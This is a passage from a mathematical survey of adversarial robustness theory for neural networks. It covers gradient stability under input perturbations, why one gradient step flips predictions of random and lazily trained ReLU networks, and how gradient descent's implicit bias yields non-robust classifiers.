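For H = 3 and m = 1,000,000, H⁶ is 729 and (log m)³ is about 2,637, so the assumption becomes τ ≤ 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ × c. In the table, all unknown constants are 1, the weights stay at their starting values (R = 0), and the bound is divided by √(mH).

| ρ | Does the assumption hold? | Bound on the relative change |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | Yes | 0.02 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Barely | 0.15 |
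| 10⁻⁴ | No | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | No | 4.2 |

A bound above 1 is uninformative because it allows the gradient to vanish or reverse. Even the entry of 0.02 is weaker than it looks, because at ρ = 10⁻⁹ the exponent in the failure probability is only about 3, which leaves roughly a 15% chance of failure.

A common attack on CIFAR-10 changes each colour value by 8/255. For a mid-grey image, this moves the input by 6% of its length, more than 100,000 times the permitted distance. Training breaks the assumption even without an attack, because with R = 1 the weights alone contribute R/√m = 0.001 to τ. A three-layer network would need a width of about 10¹⁵ to satisfy the assumption.

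Dividing by √(mH) can also understate the relative change, since √(mH) is an upper limit on the size of the gradient. When Allen-Zhu and colleagues compare the gradient's change as the weights move with the actual gradient, the depth factor is H³ instead of H^(3/2). They acknowledge that their polynomials are large and attribute this mostly to the worst-case treatment of the ReLU's kink. Smooth units would improve the bounds significantly, although the simplest argument for deep smooth networks brings back a factor exponential in depth.

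### Width, depth and initialisation

Width enters the relative bound only through √(log m), so widening the network does not reduce the effect of a given ρ. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about width in *Robustness in deep learning*, but they used the input gradient to bound a different quantity, the average effect of a random perturbation on the output of lazily trained ReLU networks.

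For the initialisation that Gao and colleagues use, with a single output, their bound on this effect divided by ρ is of order

√(L³m) e^(−m/L³) + 1

where L = H + 2 counts all the weight matrices. The exponential term peaks at m = L³/2. For three trained layers that is a width of about 63, where the term is 54, and by width 1,000 it has dropped to 0.12. Very wide networks are thus no more sensitive than moderately wide ones, whereas two bounds from 2021 grew like √m. On MNIST, Zhu and colleagues tested widths from 16 to 16,384 and saw the predicted rise and fall.

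Deeper networks were more sensitive under He initialisation, where the hidden weights have variance 2/m. Under LeCun initialisation, where the variance is 1/m, the bound shrinks by a factor of √2 with every layer, and the measured sensitivity also fell with depth.

This advantage of LeCun initialisation does not extend to the relative change in the weight gradient. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a weight matrix by a positive constant does not switch any unit on or off. It rescales the clean and attacked gradients equally, so their relative difference stays the same. The output also shrinks by the same factor of √2 per layer, which Zhu and colleagues note makes deep networks hard to train. Their measure also averages over random directions, which do far less harm than an attack.

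### A changed input and changing weights

Two claims about the weight gradient are easy to confuse:

- **Similarity across inputs:** the gradient at the attacked input resembles the gradient at the clean input.
- **Stability during training:** at any given attacked input, the gradient barely changes as the weights move.

Lemma A.5 uses a single bound for the change caused by the attack and the change caused by moving the weights, which is why it applies only to tiny attacks. But the gradient at an attacked input can change little as the weights move, even when it is very different from the clean gradient. In the two-unit network from the first section, the weight gradient at x = (1, 0.4) has rows (3, 1.2) and (−1, −0.4). At the FGSM input x′ = (0.6, 0.8), the first unit is off and the rows are (0, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8). The difference between the two gradients has 96% of the clean gradient's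 norm. The pre-activations at x′ are −0.2 and 1.4, so if each row of W_1 moves by less than 0.2, neither unit switches on or off and the gradient there does not change.

A wider layer makes the gradient less sensitive to movement of the weights, but not to movement of the input. Suppose again that the network has one wide hidden layer, of width m, and that its weights move by a total distance R. A unit flips at x′ only if its weight vector w_r moves by at least |w_r·x′|, so the movement that flips the most units changes only the weights of those nearest to zero. It flips a share of about 1.24 (R²/m)^(1/3) of the units. With R = 1, this changes the gradient by 34% at width 10,000 and by 16% at width one million, and the change tends to zero as m grows. Moving the input by an angle of 0.1 changes the gradient by 27% at either width.

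The gradient is much more stable when the activation is smooth. Gao and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights is then of order 1/√m, where m is the width. For the activation ln(1 + eᵘ), with R = 1 and a width of one million, the relative change is at most 0.05%.

### Covering the sphere

Adversarial training requires stability during training because each update uses the gradient at the attacked input rather than the clean input. But Lemma A.5 applies only within a small ball around an input fixed in advance.

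Gao and colleagues solve this with a fine grid of points on the unit sphere:

1. Choose the grid so that every point of the sphere lies within R/√m of some grid point. This takes about (√m/R)^d points.
2. Apply the lemma at every grid point, with R/√m in place of ρ.
3. Add up the failure probabilities. Each is about exp(−(mR)^(2/3) H), so the total stays tiny if (mR)^(2/3) H is well above d log(√m/R).
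4. Take any attacked input x′ and the grid point x_i nearest to it. Under the starting weights and under the moved weights alike, the gradient at x′ is close to the starting gradient at x_i. The two gradients at x′ are therefore close to each other.

The chance of failure at each grid point is so small that failure anywhere on the grid remains very unlikely. With d = 784, m = 1,000,000, R = 1 and H = 3, and constants again set to 1, the grid has about 10²³⁵² points, and the chance of failure at each would be about 10⁻¹³⁰⁰⁰.

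The attack radius ρ no longer appears. Clean and attacked inputs may lie far apart on the sphere, because each has its own nearby grid point and the argument does not require comparing their gradients. The convergence theorems can therefore allow attacks far beyond the range of Lemma A.5.

What they use is a consequence for the loss. For any two weight settings W and V in the permitted region, any input x on the sphere and any loss that is convex in the output with bounded slope,

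ℓ(f(V, x), y) ≥ ℓ(f(W, x), y) + ⟨∇_W ℓ(f(W, x), y), V − W⟩ − ‖V − W‖ · O((mR)^(1/3) H^(5/2) √(log m))

Without the last term, this inequality would define a convex function, which lies above all its tangents. The region has radius of order R/√m in each layer, so the last term is of order m^(−1/6) up to logarithms and goes to zero as the network widens.

The grid removes the limit on ρ, but the network must still be very wide. The grid spacing takes up another R/√m, so with three layers and R = 1, the assumption on τ now requires a width of about 5 × 10¹⁵.

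### Measurements on clean and attacked inputs

Training uses the gradient of the loss, which is ∇_W f multiplied by the slope of the loss at the current output. An attack also changes this slope. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives the norm of the weight gradient for logistic regression with label +1 as ‖(1 − p(x)) x‖, where p(x) is the predicted probability of the correct class.

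In the earlier linear classifier with 784 weights of 0.01, an attack with ρ = 0.25 lowers the margin by 1.96. The factor 1 − p rises from 0.002 to 0.017 for an easy example with margin 6, and from 0.50 to 0.88 for a hard example with margin 0. Both examples influence the update more, but the difference between their factors grows.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, compared the clean gradient g_c with the attacked gradient g_a through the quantity

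μ = ‖g_c‖ ‖g_a‖ (1 − cos(g_c, g_a))

They state that μ is at most of order ρ² for attacks limited in the Euclidean norm. To test how μ grows, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish the digits 1 and 2, where they could compute the worst attack exactly. As ρ, now measured in the maximum norm, rose from 0.05 to 0.3, μ grew almost quadratically, and accuracy fell on both clean and attacked images.

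The quadratic law fits logistic regression because the model's gradient changes smoothly with the input. μ is at most half the squared distance between the two gradients, so when that distance is proportional to ρ, μ is at most of order ρ². But for the output gradients of a wide ReLU layer, the kernel formula gives μ ≈ θ/(2π) at small angles, which is linear in θ. Extending the quadratic bound to such networks therefore requires a further assumption.

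Xue and colleagues also observed the conflict in two residual networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Since μ multiplies the angle by both norms, it can fall just because the losses fall. They then changed the update to limit the angle between the gradients. This raised ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 47% to 74% at ρ = 8/255, and accuracy was still 70% at four times that radius. Such a slow decline suggests that PGD was failing to find strong perturbations, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

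*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) assumes that small input changes make the average gradient on a batch approximately orthogonal to the average gradient on clean data, and reports cosine measurements that support this. However, its perturbations are meant to stop a network from learning useful features from the data, not to raise its loss.

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020) moved the weights instead of the input in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*. They froze MNIST networks at ten points during training and shifted every weight matrix along its own gradient. The relative change in the gradient grew almost exponentially with the size of the shift in 16-layer networks, and much more slowly in two-layer networks. They model this change as (1 + η)^L − 1 when each of L matrices moves by a fraction η of its norm. For a 10% shift, the formula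 gives a relative change of 0.21 with two layers and 3.6 with 16.

In lazy training, the weights move much less. At width 10,000 and R = 10, each matrix moves by 0.07% of its norm, and the formula then gives a change of about 1% over sixteen layers. The bound in Lemma A.5 is far more pessimistic because it covers the most harmful movement, while the experiment followed the gradient. The theorem behind the formula also can't cover attacks through the rewriting step, because it requires every weight change to have a bounded ratio between its largest and smallest stretch, and a rank-one change has no such bound.

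Adversarial training also recomputes the attack whenever the weights change, so x′ can change abruptly. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) compared how the gradients of several training losses change when newly initialised weights move a short way in one direction. The gradient of PGD adversarial training changed more abruptly than that of the clean loss or that of TRADES, which trains on clean examples and penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs. At ρ = 64/255, PGD adversarial training failed to converge even with correct labels, while TRADES reached about 50% training accuracy.

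## Why random and lazily trained networks give way to one gradient step

To change a prediction, an attack has to push the output across zero. How far the input must move depends on how large the output is relative to the input gradient, and on how much the gradient changes along the way. In a random network, the output is small, and the gradient is large and changes little over the short distance needed, so one gradient step is usually enough.

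### A random linear function

Suppose f(x) = w·x, where w points in a random direction and x has length 1. The smallest change to x that makes f zero is along w and has length |w·x|/‖w‖, the absolute cosine of the angle between w and x. When the input dimension d is large, w and x are almost perpendicular, and the cosine is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. For a 32 × 32 colour photograph, d = 3,072 and 1/√d ≈ 0.018.

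| Length of the step, relative to x | At d = 3,072 | Chance that the sign flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/√d | 0.9% | 38% |
| 1/√d | 1.8% | 68% |
| 2/√d | 3.6% | 95% |
| 3/√d | 5.4% | 99.7% |

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) point out in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, with high probability, flipping the sign of a random linear function takes a relative change of order 1/√d in its input, where d is the input dimension. Much smaller changes rarely work. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and 1/√d is about 1.8%. If the image is mid-grey, a change of that size shifts a typical colour value by about 2.3 levels out of 255, while the common attack on CIFAR-10 allows 8.

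### From linear to nearly linear

Now let f be nonlinear, with f(x) > 0, and suppose that its input gradient changes by at most a fraction q of its length over the distance the attack travels. If the input moves in a straight line against the gradient at x, the output falls by at least (1 − q)‖∇_x f‖ per unit of distance. A step just longer than

|f(x)| / ((1 − q) ‖∇_x f(x)‖)

therefore flips the sign. With q = 0.1 the step is 11% longer than for a linear function, and with q = 0.5 it is twice as long. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove a lemma of this kind. It reduces the problem to three estimates: the output is small, the gradient is long, and q is well below 1.

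A rough calculation gives all three for the wide ReLU layer of the previous section, f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r max(w_r·x, 0), with signs a_r = ±1 and standard Gaussian vectors w_r. The output has standard deviation √(1/2). About half the units are on, and each adds a vector of length √(d/m) to the gradient in an unrelated direction, so the gradient has length about √(d/2). The ratio of output size to gradient length is again of order 1/√d. If the input turns by an angle θ, a fraction θ/π of the units switch on or off, and the gradient changes by √(2θ/π) of its length. At θ = 0.018 this change is 11%. For a step of length 1/√d, the relative change shrinks as d^(−1/4), so the layer becomes more nearly linear at this scale as the dimension grows.

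This estimate of q applies to a change chosen independently of the weights, but a gradient step depends on them. Much of the work in proving the theorems is handling that dependence.

### From shrinking layers to one wide layer

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this type in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. The theorem requires the ratio of each layer's width to the previous layer's to tend to zero, while the last hidden layer's width still grows with d. Under these conditions, for any fixed input, gradient flow flips the sign of the network's output with probability tending to 1. The length of its path is 1/√d times the input's norm, up to logarithmic factors.

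The proof works even if the gradient changes direction, because gradient flow can follow a turning gradient as long as it does not vanish. A random matrix that maps many numbers to far fewer can still produce every output direction after the ReLUs remove a large share of its columns. Only about log d of the clearly active units in a layer can switch off along the path, so enough columns remain to keep the gradient from becoming short.

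Daniely and Schacham also trained MNIST networks of two to eight layers to separate even from odd digits. They scaled the images to length 28, and gradient descent found most adversarial examples within a few units of the original image. The theorem does not cover these networks because their weights were trained and every hidden layer had 100 neurons.

For networks with one hidden layer, Bubeck and colleagues replaced gradient flow with a single gradient step and removed the requirement that the layer be narrow. With smooth activations, the width can range from a modest constant to nearly exponential in d. With ReLUs, it must lie between about d(log d)² and exp(d^0.24).

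The lower limit on m comes from the ReLU's kink. The proof uses a fine grid over the ball around x to cover every possible step. However fine the grid, some units may switch on or off between a grid point and its neighbours. Bubeck and colleagues show that at most 4d units switch near any grid point. If m is far larger than d, these units change the gradient by only a small fraction, of order √(d/m) up to logarithms.

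They also note that the direction Σ_r a_r w_r, which does not depend on the input, works for ReLU networks. Its cosine with the gradient at a typical input is about 1/√2, so the step needs to be only about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient. An attacker could therefore prepare one perturbation in advance and choose only its sign for each input.

In experiments with random networks, the step needed to flip the output, relative to the size of the input, shrank like 1/√d with the input dimension d and hardly depended on the width m. With one hidden layer and both d and m above 50, a gradient step flipped the output for every sampled input. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, but deeper networks needed larger d and m.

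### Splitting the change across layers

Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The result requires the narrowest layer, counting the input, to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Large enough widths satisfy this if they are polynomials of one another. With probability 1 − γ, a gradient step of relative length c√(log(1/γ)/d) flips the sign of the output, where c grows exponentially with depth.

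The output is small compared with the gradient for the same reason as in the linear case. Flipping the sign of all the weights into a unit switches it between on and off, and the flipped weights are just as likely as the original ones. The gradient at x therefore has the same distribution as if a separate coin toss had decided whether each unit is on, and it points in a uniformly random direction. Since f(x) = ∇_x f · x, the output is typically smaller than the product of the lengths of the gradient and x by a factor of √d.

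The harder part is to show that the gradient stays nearly constant. Write D_j for the activation pattern of layer j at x, and D_j′ for the pattern at x′. Changing the patterns one layer at a time splits the difference of the gradients into H terms (the network here has no fixed matrix A):

∇_x f(x) − ∇_x f(x′) = Σ_j aᵀ D_H W_H ⋯ D_(j+1) W_(j+1) · (D_j − D_j′) · W_j D′_(j−1) W_(j−1) ⋯ D′_1 W_1

For two hidden layers, the sum is

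aᵀ D_2 W_2 (D_1 − D_1′) W_1 + aᵀ (D_2 − D_2′) W_2 D_1′ W_1

Each term has three factors: the gradient from layer j to the output, the units that flipped in layer j, and the gradient from the input to layer j. The two-unit network from the first section has only one term. The first unit switches off between (1, 0.4) and the FGSM input (0.6, 0.8), so the term is 3·(1, −1) = (3, −3), which equals the difference between the gradients (2, −4) and (−1, −1).

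The bound must hold for every x′ in a ball. Once the ball has passed through the narrowest layer before layer j, which Bartlett and colleagues call the bottleneck, its image has at most as many dimensions as that layer has units. The number of grid points needed to cover the image grows exponentially with its dimension. With cells one hundredth as wide as the ball's radius, their counting formula gives up to 10⁹²¹⁶ points for a 3,072-dimensional input, but only up to 10³⁰⁰ after a layer of 100 units. The proof therefore starts a new grid at each bottleneck.

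If layer j is not much wider than its bottleneck, only a small share of its units can flip, and the output's gradient with respect to the layer points in a random direction that puts little weight on those units. If the layer is much wider, the argument for a single wide layer applies, with the bottleneck in place of the input.

### Any width, and almost any activation

Montanari and Wu (2022) proved in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that exponentially wide networks are not safer, a case that the upper limits on width had left open. Their theorem has no upper limit on width and holds for any fixed depth. The activation must be continuous and not constant, and its derivative must exist and be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial.

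The proof follows the function only along the gradient direction, rather than controlling it on a whole ball. The parts of the vectors w_r perpendicular to x are independent of the numbers w_r·x that enter the first layer, so even when these numbers are known, the proof can treat the perpendicular parts as freshly drawn. This gives the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the step.

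For a single ReLU layer, the limiting formula gives the same probabilities as the table for linear functions. A step of relative length 1/√d flips the sign in 68% of cases, and a step of 2/√d in 95%.

### Very deep networks and balance

The attack can fail in very deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues consider random ReLU networks with depth H of at least d³ and layers of equal width, between (Hd)²⁰ and exp(√H). With probability at least 0.9, the relative difference between the outputs at any two inputs of length 1 is at most of order √(log d/d). Such a network assigns almost every input to the same class, so an attack has no other class to reach.

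The reason is that each random layer brings two inputs closer together, by the distance formula given earlier. Two inputs 90 degrees apart are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and 5 after a hundred. For MNIST's 784 pixels, the theorem requires 482 million layers with more than 10²³¹ units each, so it shows that some limit on depth is necessary but has little bearing on practical networks.

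Montanari and Wu object that this example is unbalanced, since the output has the same sign everywhere. If each sign covers a fixed share of the sphere, then in high dimension most points lie close to the boundary between the two regions and so have adversarial examples nearby. A deep function may still be too rough for a single gradient step to find them.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses this idea to prove a theorem about convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. If the first layer's weights are suitably random, rotating the input is equivalent to redrawing them. With odd activations such as tanh, the network's output is positive and negative equally often across the rotated inputs, so adversarial examples exist at any depth and width. For ReLUs, the theorem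 requires a fixed depth.

The guaranteed relative distance is at most of order 1/√c, where c is the number of channels at each position. An ordinary colour image has three channels per pixel, too few for the theorem to give a useful distance. The proof also doesn't include a method for finding the perturbation.

Daniely and Mehalel returned to near-linearity and obtained both a method for finding adversarial examples and the better distance. In their random convolutional networks, one gradient step flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. If most entries of the input are not close to zero, the step's length relative to the input's is of order 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in the input. They assume a fixed depth, a number of channels that does not grow much from layer to layer, and a twice differentiable activation. The last assumption excludes the ReLU, though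 they conjecture that similar ideas would cover it.

### Networks trained in the lazy regime

Training might be expected to remove a weakness of random weights. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, showed that it need not do so if the weights stay close to their start. They use the wide ReLU layer from above, with inputs of length 1 and fixed output signs. Their theorem specifies:

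- **Weight movement:** each unit's weight vector ends within R/√m of its starting value, for some constant R.
- **Width:** m is at least d^2.4 and at least a constant times log(1/γ), and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24).
- **Attack:** one step along the input gradient, of length C/‖∇_x f‖, which is of order 1/√d.

For any input fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − γ, the step flips the prediction of every network in the permitted region at once. The result therefore holds however training chose the weights within that region, including by adversarial training. It also extends to any distribution of inputs of length 1. On average over the starting weights, the step fails on at least one network in the region for at most a share γ of the inputs, so the probability that this share exceeds 10% is at most 10γ. Otherwise, every network in the region has a robust error of at least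 90%.

The permitted movement changes the output by at most R and flips at most about R√m of the m units. The gradient's length stays at least √d/4, so when d is large, training cannot shrink the gradient enough to prevent the attack.

The constant C must grow with R, because the step has to cancel whatever training has added to the output. For MNIST, the gradient at initialization has length √(784/2) ≈ 19.8. About half the units are on at a given input, so with R = 10 the weight movement can add as much as about 5 to the output at that input. Canceling that would take a step of about 0.25, a quarter of the length of the image. So an attack of order 1/√d is not always small at this dimension.

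Wang and colleagues tested the theorem on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, shrinking the images to vary d from 25 to 784. They trained networks of width 1,000 to 100,000 and stopped if any unit moved further than R/√m, with R between 10 and 40. All the networks had a test error below 1%. The length of the smallest gradient step that changed the prediction was nearly proportional to 1/√d and increased with R.

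They then used adversarial training, moving the weights back into the permitted region after every update, and tested the networks with PGD. At width 1,000 and R = 10, robust accuracy fell sharply near ρ = 5/√d, which is 0.18 for full-size images, and was zero just above this radius. With ρ fixed at 0.2 and d at 784, networks became completely robust to PGD once each unit could move slightly further than 25/√m.

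Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. But 25/√m depends on the width m in the same way as their definition of that regime. At width 1,000, 25/√m is 0.79, less than 3% of the length of a typical starting weight vector.

A rough estimate suggests that robustness depends on the size of R relative to √d. To withstand a perturbation of size ρ = 0.2 with a gradient of length 19.8, the output must be at least about 4. Moving the weights can add only about R/2 to the output, so R must be at least about 8. In general, R must be at least about ρ√(2d). This does not rule out the robust networks near initialisation that some convergence proofs assume, but it does require R to grow with the dimension.

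### The conditions at realistic sizes

The next table sets every unknown constant to 1 and the failure probability γ to 5%.

| Theorem | Condition | At d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, smooth units | d ≥ ln(m/γ) ln(1/γ) | Holds at any practical width |
| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU | m ≥ d(ln d)² and (ln m)⁴ ln(1/γ) ≤ d/ln d | Width above 198,000 and below 29 |
| Bartlett and colleagues, three hidden layers | d and all widths ≥ (3 ln m)⁷²⁰ ln(1/γ) | Fails; equal widths would have to be about 10³¹⁰⁰ |
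| Montanari and Wu, one ReLU layer | Failure probability includes 2(d^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4)) | At least 47% at width 10,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | d^2.4 ≤ m ≤ exp(d^0.24) | Width above 234 million and below 963 |

Two of the conditions cannot be satisfied at this size. No width satisfies the lazy training condition until d reaches about three million. Different constants would change these figures, but the ReLU theorems are best read as describing how the attack scales with dimension. The evidence for networks of ordinary size comes from the experiments, which found the 1/√d law at dimensions as low as 25.

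### Why a stable input gradient helps the attacker

Stable gradients help training because updates computed at one point remain valid nearby. A stable input gradient also helps an attacker, because the direction computed at x still lowers the output at the end of the step.

In a ReLU network without biases, f(x) = ∇_x f · x. If the gradient is stable, the length of the shortest successful attack relative to the length of x is therefore close to the absolute cosine between the gradient and x. In the two-unit network at x = (1, 0.4), this cosine is 0.083, and a step of length 0.09 against the gradient brings the output to zero without switching any unit on or off.

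If the gradient stays nearly constant along an attack's path, a network is robust only if the gradient is small relative to the output. To withstand an attack of 6% of the input's length, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the input must exceed 0.06, which is more than three times the typical value for a random function at d = 3,072. A linear classifier can achieve this if its weights align closely enough with the data. If the cosine is smaller, the network can withstand the attack only if its gradient changes along the path before the output reaches zero.

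A quickly changing gradient can make a single-step attack fail while the network remains vulnerable to PGD. Daniely's theorem also shows that nearby adversarial examples can exist even where the network is not nearly linear.

### Outside the theorems

The theorem for lazy training covers only networks with one hidden layer and width up to order exp(d^0.24). Montanari and Wu removed the width limit, but only for random weights. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) gives a more favourable result for very wide trained networks, in a different setting.

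They study regression on noisy data, with the input dimension fixed while the number of examples n grows. The target function must have smoothness s > d/2, which roughly means that it has more than d/2 derivatives. A sufficiently wide network, trained without attacks and stopped at the right time, then has an expected worst-case squared error within radius ρ of order

ρ² + n^(−2s/(2s+d)), for s ≥ 1

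No method can achieve a better rate over all such functions.

This does not contradict the theorem of Wang and colleagues, because d is fixed here and 1/√d does not shrink. Hou and colleagues also start from two identical halves whose outputs cancel, so the initial output and its input gradient are zero everywhere, and the one-step attack has no long random gradient to exploit at the start. However, the smoothness condition is severe. For MNIST images, the target would need more than 392 derivatives.

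The advantage also depends on stopping early. If training continues until the network fits the noise exactly, Hou and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows at least like log(nρ^d), provided nρ^d tends to infinity. At ρ = 0.1 and d = 10, nρ^d exceeds 1 only with more than ten billion examples. In their experiments, the error fell and then rose in one, five and ten dimensions, but it levelled off in five and ten dimensions. A network of width 100,000 trained on ten points developed sharp peaks at the noisy examples.

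*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) had already extended a similar result from overfitted linear models to two-layer networks in the NTK regime. Hou and colleagues object that the paper's assumptions about the target effectively reduce the network to a linear model.

Structure in the data can also make a network vulnerable. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, on a particular data set, a network trained in the NTK regime relies on the first coordinate. Whatever a data point's other coordinates are, the prediction is positive if the first is at least 0.73 and negative if it is at most −0.95γ, where γ is a parameter between 7 and a small multiple of √d. An attacker can therefore ignore the random part of the gradient and change only the first coordinate.

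Multiplying all the first-layer weights by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, so the theorem of Wang and colleagues also covers lazily trained networks scaled up in this way. The theorem can therefore apply to networks with large weights, but it does not cover networks whose weight vectors have turned far from their random starting directions.

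## What ordinary training does to robustness

Once training has turned the weight vectors far from their random starting directions, a network's robustness depends on which solution training has reached. An overparameterised network can fit its training examples in many ways, some far more robust than others, and the ordinary loss does not distinguish between them. Gradient descent still favours some of these solutions, a tendency called its implicit bias. For ReLU networks, the favoured solutions have a large margin, measured relative to the size of the weights rather than as a distance in input space.

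### A margin in weight space

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its trained weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by α^L, for some fixed L > 0. With one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ_j v_j max(w_j·x + b_j, 0), and L = 2 if training changes v_j, w_j and b_j alike. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li (2019) and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky (2020) proved a theorem about homogeneous ReLU networks under the logistic loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose that the average loss at some time falls below (ln 2)/n. Every training example is then on the correct side, because a single misclassified one would contribute at least (ln 2)/n. From there the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction W/‖W‖ converges to that of a stationary point of this problem:

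minimise ½‖W‖² subject to y_i f(W, x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example

Because of the scaling property, this amounts to making the smallest value of y_i f(W, x_i) as large as possible for a fixed weight norm. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, known as the KKT conditions, but Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, note that it need not be the best solution. The central condition is

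W = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_W f(W, x_i), with λ_i ≥ 0

where λ_i can be positive only for examples with y_i f(W, x_i) = 1. Each vector w_j is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs.

For a linear classifier of fixed weight norm, the smallest margin is proportional to the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, so a large margin means robustness. For a network the two can conflict. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example with d training inputs x_i = √d e_i, where e_i is the i-th coordinate vector and half the labels are +1. Two networks fit them with one hidden unit per example and v_i = y_i:

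| | With thresholds | Without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vector w_i | 2x_i/d | x_i/d |
| Bias b_i | −1 | 0 |
| y_i f(x_i) | 1 | 1 |
| Squared norm of all weights | 2d + 4 | d + 1 |
| Change needed to flip a prediction | at least √d/2 | at most 2√2 |

At d = 784 the inputs have length 28. The first network withstands any change shorter than 14, while a change of 2.8 can flip the second network's classification. In the second network, every input is exactly at the switching point of all the other units, so an attacker can slightly activate all 392 units of the opposite class, and their contributions add up. The first network's negative biases prevent this, but they add to its weight norm, so the second network has the better margin in weight space.

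### One shift for every training example

Vardi and colleagues then proved that the stationary points themselves can be vulnerable. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of any width, under these assumptions:

- All n training inputs have length √d, and each class makes up at least a share c of them.
- If p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, n is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

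Then, at every stationary point, subtracting a single vector z from the positive training examples and adding it to the negative ones flips the network's classification of every example. This vector is a positive multiple of Σ_i y_i x_i, and its length is at most of order √(d/(c²n)). A network with a threshold for each example, like the one in the table, fits the same data and withstands changes of order √d.

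The proof uses the fact that when v_j is positive, w_j is a sum of the vectors y_i x_i with non-negative coefficients. Since the inputs are nearly orthogonal, w_j then has a non-negative inner product with Σ_i y_i x_i. When v_j is negative, the inner product is non-positive. Subtracting z from a positive example therefore never raises the input to a unit with positive v_j, and it raises the input to units with negative v_j. The first part of the shift brings any inactive units with negative v_j to the point where they switch on, and the rest lowers the output from 1 to −1 or below. Since z depends only on the training data, it works against every network that gradient flow could reach.

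The condition severely limits n, the number of examples. At d = 3,072, it allows at most 1,024 examples if they are exactly orthogonal. If the inputs point in random directions, a typical inner product is √d ≈ 55, and the condition allows only about eight.

In experiments, the effect appears well beyond this limit. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random inputs of dimension d between 100 and 1,000, using up to d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 at d = 1,000). At least 92% of the examples ended with margins within 10% of the smallest, and a single shift much shorter than √d flipped the network's classification of all of those. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 hardly changed the length of the shift.

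### Clusters and averaged features

Frei and colleagues extended the result to new inputs and large training sets by requiring the cluster centres, rather than the individual examples, to be nearly orthogonal. Each input is one of k cluster centres μ_1, …, μ_k, all of length √d, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ ≤ 1 per coordinate. All inputs in a cluster share a label. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples and may grow faster than any fixed power of d.

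With high probability over the training set, every stationary point classifies almost all new inputs correctly. But a shift along the signed sum of the cluster centres, Σ_j y_j μ_j, flips almost all of these predictions. Its length is at most of order √(d/(c²k)), where c here is the smaller class's share of the clusters. For large d, a network with one thresholded unit per cluster is just as accurate and withstands changes of length up to √d/8.

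A linear classifier with weights Σ_j y_j μ_j/d shows where √(d/k) comes from. If the centres are orthogonal, its output at each centre is +1 or −1 and its gradient has length √(k/d). A step of length √(d/k) along or against the gradient therefore brings the output to zero. Trained ReLU networks need not be linear, but they are also sensitive to all k cluster directions at once.

The assumption on the clusters is

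k(max |μ_i·μ_j| + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10

With σ = 1, the noise is about as long as the cluster centres, and even two orthogonal clusters require d to be about 1.4 million. With σ = 1/√d, the noise has length about 1, and nine orthogonal clusters satisfy the assumption at d = 3,072. In this low-noise case, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would withstand input changes of order √d. The training data therefore contain enough information for a robust classifier, but the ReLU network does not learn one.

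These results describe a limit that training never reaches. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) follows gradient descent for a finite number of steps from a small random start, assuming exactly orthogonal centres, noise with σ = 1 and fixed output weights. After a number of steps inversely proportional to the step size, the weight vector of every positive unit is close to a multiple of the sum of all positive centres, and the weight vector of every negative unit is close to a multiple of the sum of all negative centres. The network is accurate on new inputs, but an input shift of order √(d/k) reduces its accuracy almost to zero.

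The proof requires the dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of examples n to be at least of order k⁷, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, with constants set to 1, that is ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. The averaging also appeared in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

Labels that identify the cluster can prevent the averaging. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict which of the k clusters an input came from, then added up the probabilities within each class. Under similar assumptions, gradient descent aligns each unit with one centre, and the two-class prediction withstands attacks of order √d. Li and colleagues also construct a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but fails against attacks of order √(d/k), so robustness depends on which solution gradient descent finds as well as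 on the labels.

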